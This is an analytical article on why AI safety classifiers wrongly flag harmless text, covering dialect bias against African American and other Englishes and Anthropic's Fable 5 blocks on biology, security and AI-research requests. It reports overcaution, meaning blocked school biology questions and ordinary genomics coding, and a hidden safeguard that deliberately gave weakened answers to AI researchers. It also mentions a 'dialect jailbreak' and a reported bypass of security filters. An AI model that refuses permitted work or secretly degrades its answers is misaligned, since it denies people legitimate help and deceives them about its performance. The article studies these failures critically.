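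The tool detects a real dialect, but its estimates are weak evidence of any one person's race. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, and some people who do are not African American. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool's estimates with the race that Twitter users reported in a survey and found a correlation of only 0.21. The tool can also assign a high probability on very little evidence. One tweet in a sample in *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) contains only "Smh" (shaking my head) after cleaning, and the tool gives it a 90% probability of being AAE.

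The tool's most serious weakness for research on false flags is that it may make the results circular. It analyzes words one at a time, and the words it associates with AAE include disguised swear words such as "bxtch". If the same words raise a toxicity classifier's scores, those scores will rise with the estimated probability of AAE even if the dialect's grammar has no effect on them. Garg and colleagues prefer dialect labels from people for this reason. They also describe a dataset that records authors' race from their Twitter profiles. In it, "bitch" and the form of the n-word ending in -a, which many Black speakers have reclaimed, were more typical of white authors than of Black ones.

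### Two studies of Twitter classifiers from 2019

Two studies in 2019 showed that classifiers flagged African American English (AAE) more often. Those classifiers were far smaller than today's guard models, so the studies' figures describe an earlier generation of systems.

Sap and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. The Davidson collection (2017) holds about 25,000 tweets found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. The Founta collection (2018) holds about 100,000 tweets and began with a random sample. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta collection. For the labels "hate speech" and "hateful", the correlations were only −0.06 and 0.14. Annotators linked the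 dialect mostly with rudeness and much less with attacks on a group.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its errors on held-out tweets.

| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: harmful label missed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
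| Founta: harmful or spam label missed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were stricter with AAE, wrongly flagging more tweets and missing fewer offensive ones. The 46.3% may count some errors that aren't false alarms, because the tweets not labelled "offensive" include some labelled "hate speech", and calling one of those offensive only confuses two harmful labels. On the other hand, the test treats the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so if they labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, this counted as a success.

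The Davidson classifier gave other tweets in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned ones. In the study's second set of tweets, from survey participants who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This comparison doesn't depend on the dialect tool, and the ratio between the two groups is about 1.5 instead of 2.1.

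Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the test to five datasets. Besides the two above, they used one by Golbeck and others (2017), the Waseem and Hovy set with its many tweets about sport, and a set by Waseem (2016) that feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled. Their classifiers were linear models that add up weights for words and short phrases. They applied each classifier to tweets from users whose language the Blodgett tool rated at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned.

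| Training collection and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

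The one clear exception was the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy set, which flagged racism half as often in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones, though it flagged fewer than 1 in 300 tweets in either group as racist. Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so the ratios compare all flags, not just false ones. Davidson and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a real difference in how often the two groups of tweets were abusive. But they expected more racism and hate speech in the white-aligned group, because African Americans are so often the targets of both.

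### Annotators, sampling and subject

One explanation for these results is that the annotators were prejudiced. To test how annotators affect the labels, Sap and colleagues (2019) had workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers called AAE tweets offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Only the information about race made a statistically significant difference to how often workers said an AAE tweet offended them personally, reducing it from 26.9% of ratings to 18.0%.

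Besides naming the dialect, the instructions explained that certain words, including the reclaimed form of the n-word, are usually harmless when Black people use them. Some workers may have changed their ratings because they learned this from the instructions, and others, as the researchers acknowledge, because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. In the later study of annotators' attitudes, racist beliefs only weakly predicted harsher ratings of AAE posts, so ignorance of the dialect may well have mattered more than hostility to its speakers.

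Better annotators would not necessarily have solved the problem. The activists who labelled Waseem's set presumably had little hostility to Black speakers, yet the classifier trained on their labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a classifier trained on perfect labels could still learn, and even amplify, a link between AAE and abuse.

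Keyword sampling can create a link between a dialect and the harmful label. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a hate speech lexicon. Some of the terms common in African American English (AAE) were also especially frequent on Twitter, so they think the search brought too many AAE tweets into the Davidson collection. The search also found only tweets that contained a listed term, so it would have missed a harmless tweet like "I did not mean to say dat". Only 17% of the collection was labeled harmless.

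Other tools may remove harmless AAE before anyone builds a reference set. Blodgett and colleagues found that language-identification software did poorly on AAE, so a developer who keeps only "English" text may discard some of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and others, who found that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections for training language models, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters screen it out.

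These figures weaken an argument by Sabadin and colleagues that a shortage of data cannot be the whole problem, since AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data. AAE makes up very little of that English text.

Differences in subject matter are harder to rule out. If users in one group mostly tweet about arguments with friends and users in the other mostly tweet about the weather, a classifier will flag the first group's tweets more often, whatever dialect they use. A fair test therefore has to compare the same message written in both dialects.

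### The same requests in six varieties of English

*Not Safe for All*, the audit of image-generator filters mentioned at the start, ran such a test in August 2026. It began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, of which 2,216 came from a collection of harmful image requests and 2,400 were harmless prompts expanded from photo captions. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard one that describes the same picture.

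The researchers tested three filters that screen prompts before they reach the generator. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier from 2022, Latent Guard is the similarity filter described earlier, and the third is OpenAI's moderation service. Each cell shows the share of harmless prompts flagged, followed by the share of harmful prompts missed.

| Variety | NSFW-T | Latent Guard | OpenAI moderation |
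|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% / 28.4% | 3.8% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% / 11.9% | 8.1% / 47.6% | 0.1% / 73.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% / 23.9% | 2.8% / 54.8% | 0.2% / 71.8% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% / 25.9% | 8.6% / 58.1% | 0.3% / 71.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% / 30.6% | 1.3% / 65.4% | 0.2% / 70.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% / 26.8% | 6.5% / 58.3% | 0.2% / 74.6% |

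The NSFW-T filter flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English (AAE) as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. It also caught more harmful prompts in AAE, as it would have with a lower flagging threshold. In Chicano English, its rate of false flags was 28 percentage points higher than in standard English, but its rate of missed harm was less than 5 points lower, so it was much worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. It made fewer errors of both kinds in Jamaican English than in standard English, so the audit's term "dialect penalty" fits only some dialects.

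Latent Guard also flagged more prompts in four of the five dialects. These prompts are harmful by the audit's own labels, so the extra flags are correct, although *Not Safe for All* describes them as over-flagging. The higher scores still show that the filter responds to more than a prompt's meaning.

OpenAI's service erred in the other direction. Its miss rate for harmful prompts was 3.1 percentage points higher in AAE than in standard English and 4.6 points higher in Jamaican English, or about 69 and 102 more missed prompts out of 2,216. In a smaller test, it caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

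The service's overall miss rate of about 70% overstates how badly it performs, because more than a third of the "harmful" prompts ask for logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which a service built to moderate text has little reason to block. The service flagged only about 5 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English, so this test was unlikely to reveal a tendency to flag harmless prompts in dialect.

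The problem lay mostly in how the systems process text. Without safeguards, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about equally harmful pictures from standard and dialect prompts. But when the researchers added PromptGuard, which attaches a learned safety text to the prompt, the pictures matched the request clearly less well for 40% to 50% of the harmless dialect prompts, compared with about 20% of the standard ones. A safeguard that corrects the picture during generation did this to fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in every dialect. The researchers judged the match with an automatic score, which can also drop when the style or layout changes.

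### Testing whether the filters react to unfamiliar text

A filter might flag dialect only because the text is unusual. To check this, the researchers added random typos to the standard version of each dialect prompt until it differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, then ran it through the filters. They measured the difference with CLIP, the model that turns text into numbers for the image generator. If unusual text were the only cause, typos should have about the same effect as dialect.

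Typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, whereas African American English (AAE) raised it by 17 points and Chicano English by 28. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

The other two filters had more mixed results, although *Not Safe for All* presents the typo test as a general confirmation of dialect bias. Latent Guard's false-positive rate rose by 4.3 points with AAE and by 3.1 points with matching typos, so most of that increase could come from unfamiliar text. With Jamaican English, typos raised the rate more than the dialect did. For OpenAI's service, typos account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of extra missed harm in Jamaican English and just over a third of the extra missed harm in AAE.

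The typo test has limits even for NSFW-T. That filter uses a different language model from CLIP, so two texts that are equally distant by CLIP's measure may not be equally unusual by the filter's. Typos also garble the words that make a prompt alarming. A prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" scored 0.77, but one misspelled version scored 0.13. A dialect version usually leaves such words intact, so for harmful prompts the comparison makes the effect of dialect look larger than it is.

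The typos also don't control for how formal the text is. The harmless standard prompts are clipped lists of photographic terms, while the rewritten versions often read like casual speech. In one example, a station scene with "headlights and interior lights glowing" became one with "headlights and inside lights all glowing and stuff", and its score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. Many people who speak standard English also say "and stuff". The researchers would have needed a third version of each prompt, in casual standard English, to separate dialect from informality.

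To check that the rewriting preserved the meaning, the researchers had another model translate every dialect prompt back into standard English, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5% of the pairs. But translating back would remove any exaggerated slang that GPT-5.4 had added, so this check could not have detected a caricature of the dialect. No native speaker wrote or reviewed the prompts, and the researchers don't claim that the prompts represent how any community writes.

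### Word choice or grammar

The fix depends on whether classifiers react to a dialect's vocabulary or its grammar. If a few words cause the false flags, a developer can collect harmless examples containing those words, but if the grammar causes them, the developer needs harmless examples of ordinary conversation in the dialect.

Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the reclaimed form of the n-word, and then only tweets that contained "bitch". Most of the differences between the groups shrank. The ratio for harassment, for example, fell from 1.4 to 1.1 with either word. But several of these comparisons were unlikely to show a difference, because the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta collections gave a harmful label to at least 99% of the tweets with either word from either group.

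These two words explain no more than a quarter of the difference between the groups in the study. The classifier trained on the Davidson collection labelled 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. One word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the other in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if no Black-aligned tweet contained both, the words could add at most about 3.5 points to the difference.

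Sap and colleagues reached a similar result in 2019. Taking one word at a time, they removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlations. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta collection, where the correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they removed tweets containing the reclaimed form of the n-word.

Dozens of words together might explain why some dialects are flagged more often, though no single word does. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of grammar and word choice directly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, which Haq and Saldías cite as evidence that differences in both can change how a classifier judges a text.

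Unusual grammar in general can't explain the false flags in the paired prompts of *Not Safe for All*. More probably, NSFW-T reacts to particular markers, such as "lil" or a dropped final g, that were common in the harmful text it learned from. The filter treated Indian English, which the audit describes as keeping standard grammar while using distinctive words, almost exactly like standard English. That result alone is consistent with grammar causing the false flags, but Jamaican English departs much further from standard grammar, and NSFW-T flagged its harmless prompts only half as often.

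In 2018, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can simply mean "him", so the phrase acts as a pronoun but contains a swear word. A developer whose harmless examples of swearing were all for emphasis might still miss this use.

The cleanest test would change one grammatical feature at a time. A demonstration tool by Ghimire includes sentence pairs that do this, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", which differ only in the word "is". With enough of these pairs, written by people who speak the dialect, a researcher could measure each feature's effect.

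### Retraining a filter with a little dialect text

To find the cause of the false flags, *Not Safe for All* also trained its own filters, using the same type of model as NSFW-T and nine-tenths of the paper's prompts. All versions of a prompt were kept together in either the training set or the test set. The paper varied the share of training prompts in dialect while keeping the total number fixed. It repeated each run ten times and averaged the results.

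The table gives the lowest accuracy among twelve groups (harmful and harmless examples in each of six varieties of English) and the average difference in false-positive rate between the dialects and standard English.

| Share of training prompts in standard English | Worst-group accuracy | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
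| 98% | 99.6% | 0.1 points |
| One-sixth (all varieties equal) | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

With no dialect text in training, mean accuracy was still 95.04%, but nearly all the errors were false flags on harmless dialect prompts. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this problem. The false flags almost disappeared when 1% of the roughly 4,150 training prompts were in dialect, which is about 42 prompts, or eight per dialect.

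At 0.5%, or about four prompts per dialect, the result depended heavily on chance. Drawing each training batch evenly from the twelve groups reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, and a more elaborate method that also concentrates on the worst-performing group reduced it to 2.9. Both improvements were smaller than the variation between runs.

*Not Safe for All* concludes that the dominance of standard English in the training data causes the penalty. Its experiment shows only that a filter can flag dialect when its training data contains none. Dialect was absent from both the harmful and the harmless examples, so the training set did not link it to harm, unlike the Davidson collection. The experiment varied the amount of dialect in the training data but did not test what happens when most of that dialect is in harmful examples.

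A filter may flag a dialect it has never seen if the harmful and harmless prompts it learned from differ in style, as they may have here. The harmless prompts are mostly strings of keywords such as "35mm lens" and "film grain", whereas the harmful prompts quoted in the audit are full sentences describing a scene. A filter could score well just by distinguishing lists from sentences. Rewriting a harmless list as casual speech would then make it look more like the harmful prompts. This would also explain why the filter hardly ever missed harmful prompts in dialect.

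Eight examples per dialect would probably not be enough for a real classifier. The worst-group accuracy of 99.95% shows that the task was easy, while good guard models score about 89 on WildGuardMix. One language model wrote all the training and test prompts in dialect, so a few examples could be enough to learn its patterns, whereas human speakers vary much more. Each prompt also kept its original label in every dialect, which removed any effect of annotators misreading AAE.

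### Current guard models

Some older classifiers with this problem are still available. Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a public toxicity model trained on comments that Jigsaw released for a competition, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" score was 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for standard English. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores produced most of the difference in average toxicity.

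That test has the same weaknesses as the 2019 tests. The tweets in the two groups cover different topics, the Blodgett tool chose them, and the false-positive rates are calculated as if all 20,000 were harmless. The test shows that the pattern persists in a classifier of the older type.

Haq and Saldías recently found the opposite pattern in language models. They asked two open chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to continue 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The models almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE or Singaporean English, but refused more often when it was in standard English and the user said he was Black. Haq and Saldías infer that safety training has taught the models to react to explicit identity words but not to dialect.

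The study calls the effect a "dialect jailbreak", but most of the openings were ordinary encyclopedia text, so fewer refusals mostly helped users. However, the answers to dialect speakers were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The study used only one AAE instruction, which contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", so the effect might depend on that wording. A chat model's refusals also don't show how a separate guard model would score the same message.

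OpenAI's moderation service, the system in these studies closest to a current guard model, missed slightly more harm in dialect text but did not raise more false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues tested current guard models across languages, but not across dialects of English. None of these studies ran a guard model such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard on AAE, so the 46% figure from 2019 is not a reliable estimate for today's products.

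Guard models will probably do better but still make some errors. They start from language models trained on vast amounts of general text, and Tu and colleagues found that such models can learn from a few hundred exceptions. A guard may therefore already correctly interpret "his ass" when it means "him". But if AAE makes up less than 0.2% of the underlying model's training text, and harmless AAE is as rare in the safety examples, the guard has had little chance to learn harmless uses of the dialect.

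## Flagged topics and professions: biology, security and AI research

Unlike dialect, subject matter can be evidence that a request is dangerous. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon has to ask about pathogens, and most people rarely do. But virologists and vaccine developers routinely ask about them, in the same technical terms and with the same level of detail. Scientists' work can also overlap with an attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In computer security, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and an analyst who takes malware apart may have to paste malicious code into the conversation.

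Professionals in these fields often differ from attackers in who they are and who authorised their work, and a message seldom proves either. Sometimes the person writing the message doesn't know the purpose of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so their questions would have looked sincere.

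A subject can therefore be strong evidence of harm even though nearly everyone who raises it is innocent. Suppose a million people use a system and five of them want help with a biological weapon. All five ask about dangerous viruses, and so do 5,000 scientists, students and patients. The subject has a likelihood ratio of 200, because 100% of the dangerous users and 0.5% of the harmless ones ask about it. Yet the odds that someone asking about it is dangerous are only 5 to 5,000, or 1 to 1,000.

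A developer with a perfectly representative reference set might still block all 5,005 people. Blocking them does less expected damage if a missed attacker does more than 1,000 times as much damage as a false flag. If the set contains too few harmless questions about viruses, the ratio might appear to be 2,000 and the odds 1 to 100. The developer would then block everyone even if a missed attacker did only 150 times as much damage as a false flag. Users get the same refusal whether the developer is being cautious or relying on false information.

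### Biology requests on Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 as its most capable public model. When its classifiers flag a request, a weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened with most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

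An average like this can be low even when the rate for one profession is near 100%. If 2% of sessions concern biology and every one of them falls back, biology adds only two percentage points to the total, but biologists are paying for a model they rarely get to use.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's classifiers blocked 43.

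| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long the body takes to replenish phosphocreatine, a muscle fuel, after hard exercise. The write-up of the test emphasizes that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but 15 questions per subject are too few to establish that this holds in general. If the classifier blocked both subjects equally often, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten.

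The gap between biology and computer security is much too large to be chance. Anthropic's security classifiers are designed to detect tasks such as writing an exploit, which an exam question doesn't involve. In biology, the subject alone was apparently enough to trigger a flag.

The test counts all 43 blocks as false positives, and the questions were harmless. But Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The block on the giraffe question was therefore close to what Anthropic intended, and these results can't show that the reference set was skewed.

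*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a case that is harder to categorize. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and asked Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. The classifier rejected the request immediately. The task was ordinary software engineering, and Opus models had already helped Patro convert several of his laboratory's other programs, but a detailed plan for rewriting salmon would contain many genomics terms. The classifier applied the policy correctly if Anthropic meant to block everything that touched on biology, but if Anthropic meant to block only biological work, the genomics vocabulary acted as a proxy feature.

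### What the August update changed

On August 7, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution (the written rules its training data is based on) and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, built new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

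The update mainly helped clinicians and people with questions about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fallbacks could therefore have fallen by 85% on average even if students saw almost none and virologists saw no change.

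Because the examples are based on the rules, rewriting the rules can change both the policy and the skew. Taking a subject off the blocked list changes the policy. Adding a description of harmless questions about symptoms can change the skew, because it produces harmless examples that the old set may have lacked. Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving through the band of almost certainly harmless requests, so the safety margin became narrower. The 85% figure combines all of these effects.

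If the new classifier misses no more harmful requests than the old one did, it must have become better at telling harmful and harmless requests apart. If it misses more, at least part of the improvement came from accepting more risk. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use work can serve good or harmful ends), but it gives no figure for the miss rate.

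### Four categories of security request

Anthropic has described its security rules more fully than its biology rules. In July 2026, it published a list that sorts security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, bug bounties | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
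| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; most blocks are false positives within the safety margin |

When Fable turns away a penetration tester, it does so because Anthropic's policy is to block such work, even though the company knows it is routine for security professionals. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software.

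Some of the boundaries would be hard to teach from text alone. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it is benign, so the same malicious code could appear in both a harmful and a harmless example. A developer would need many contrast examples to stop the classifier from flagging the code itself.

Requests to find software flaws are also hard to label. Anthropic counts them as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaw and as low-risk if they could. The right label therefore can't be determined from the request alone, and a high-risk label may become wrong within months as other models improve. If nobody updates it, the classifier will keep treating ordinary work as dangerous.

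Fable 5 also had a wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches more ambiguous requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly will usually let through a request from within the margin, which is unlikely to be harmful.

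### The cost of blocking one reported bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable's security safeguards.

Anthropic examined the report and found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so it concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable on July 1. It acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

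Skew could be the explanation if the new harmful examples looked like ordinary programming and Anthropic added too few similar harmless ones. But Anthropic may instead have lowered the classifier's threshold, or the blocked technique may resemble ordinary debugging so closely that no classifier could separate them well.

The added protection may have been small here, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reasons to act anyway, since Fable was offline for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

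A small rise in the false-positive rate can be very disruptive for programmers because coding agents work through long sessions. For example, if a classifier checks 200 steps in a session and has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, 63% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false flag. If the chance is 1% per step, the share rises to 87%.

### Skew, margin or policy

The strongest sign of skew comes from an older model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that encoded data and long instructions with complicated conditions can set off the model's filters, which are meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its examples of encoded data include git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program.

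Programmers often paste commit hashes into conversations, and a ban on help with nuclear weapons is no reason to block them. Attackers do use codes to disguise requests, as noted on the support page. The filters probably learned from many disguised attacks and too few harmless messages with similar strings, although they may also misjudge such text because it is unfamiliar.

Something similar may happen with Fable. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, relays a report by a user named Famulare that the names of connected tools and words in the standing instructions could trigger the classifier, whatever the request. This evidence is second-hand, but it would explain why some people get flags on every task, because a laboratory's standing instructions accompany all of its requests, including one to fix a spelling mistake.

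The table gives the likeliest cause of several kinds of flag.

| Flagged request | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School biology question in June 2026 | Policy or margin | Anthropic blocked almost all biology on purpose |
| Plan for a penetration test | Policy | Anthropic lists it as high-risk |
| Scan of a public system | Margin | Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk work |
| Message containing a commit hash | Skew | The policy gives no reason to block it |
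| Rewriting genomics software | Unclear | The policy may or may not cover software for biology |
| Ordinary debugging after July 1 | Unclear | New examples, a lower threshold or real similarity could each explain it |

To investigate the unclear cases, an auditor could count the harmless training examples that involve genomics software or debugging, and check whether annotators or a language model had labelled similar requests as harmful. The auditor could also check the classifier's scores. If Patro's request only just crossed the threshold, a narrower margin would have let it through. If it scored as high as a request for help with a weapon, skew would be a more plausible explanation.

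Outsiders have neither the examples nor the scores. They can test the finished product, but The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so each test describes classifiers that may later change. An outside test can show that a classifier flags genomics software more often than other software, but not how much of the difference Anthropic chose.

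### AI research and hidden safeguards

Fable 5 also restricted AI research, at first without telling the people affected. When its safeguards detected work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

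Like the 5% figure for sessions, this average is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. If one request in a thousand came from people developing language models, 0.03% of all traffic could be 30% of their requests.

Researchers protested within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did in biology and security. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. Visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them.

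This explanation is plausible because an attacker who sees every block can reword a request until one version gets through, and a developer may need a wider safety margin to prevent that. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Even so, a hidden flag is usually worse for a harmless user than a visible one. Someone who gets a notice can rephrase the request, switch models or complain, and the complaint may give the developer a harmless example that the reference set lacked. If the answer is secretly weakened instead, the user may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Hidden flags also make it nearly impossible for users to check claims that false positives are rare.

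Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that it would hurt people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Better training data could help with Neyshabur's complaint if the classifier confuses medical AI with frontier development, but it would not resolve Howard's, because a more accurate classifier would enforce the restriction more effectively.

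### Later versions of Fable

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed its security safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, yet the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A wider margin would normally produce more false positives, so the decrease suggests that the classifier got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

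But Anthropic also changed the policy to allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a developer could reduce the number of false positives just by intentionally blocking more uses. Counting all harmless requests that the classifier blocked, whether or not the block was intended, would avoid this problem.

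Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic telling users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous security safeguards. The remaining interventions still measurably lowered performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a difference between their scores should mostly reflect the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. If the whole gap came from the safeguards, they must have affected at least about 5% of the attempts, and probably more, since a weaker model can still complete some of the tasks.

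paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. False flags may therefore leave harmless users with a model that is easier to attack as well as less capable.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% includes harmful requests, so it doesn't measure the reduction in the false-positive rate. But if harmful requests were as rare in the tests as they probably are in ordinary use, most of the decrease must have come from harmless requests.

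Fable still has strong safeguards for security and biology after the change, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which directs organisations that do beneficial work in those fields to apply for access to Mythos.

### Working scientists in the September 2026 threat report

In biology, a misuse monitor often cannot determine what the work is for, even from an account's history, its network connections and the institution involved. For its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

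The report describes five cases of biological research in more detail, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins. Everyone involved was a working scientist, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, but it banned their accounts. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company shut down the work because it could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

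In both toxin cases, the stated reason for the ban was that the users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Evasion clearly breaks the rules, but it is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose, because everyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to get around the restrictions, whether they are students or weapons scientists. Among those users, evasion has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for a dangerous purpose.

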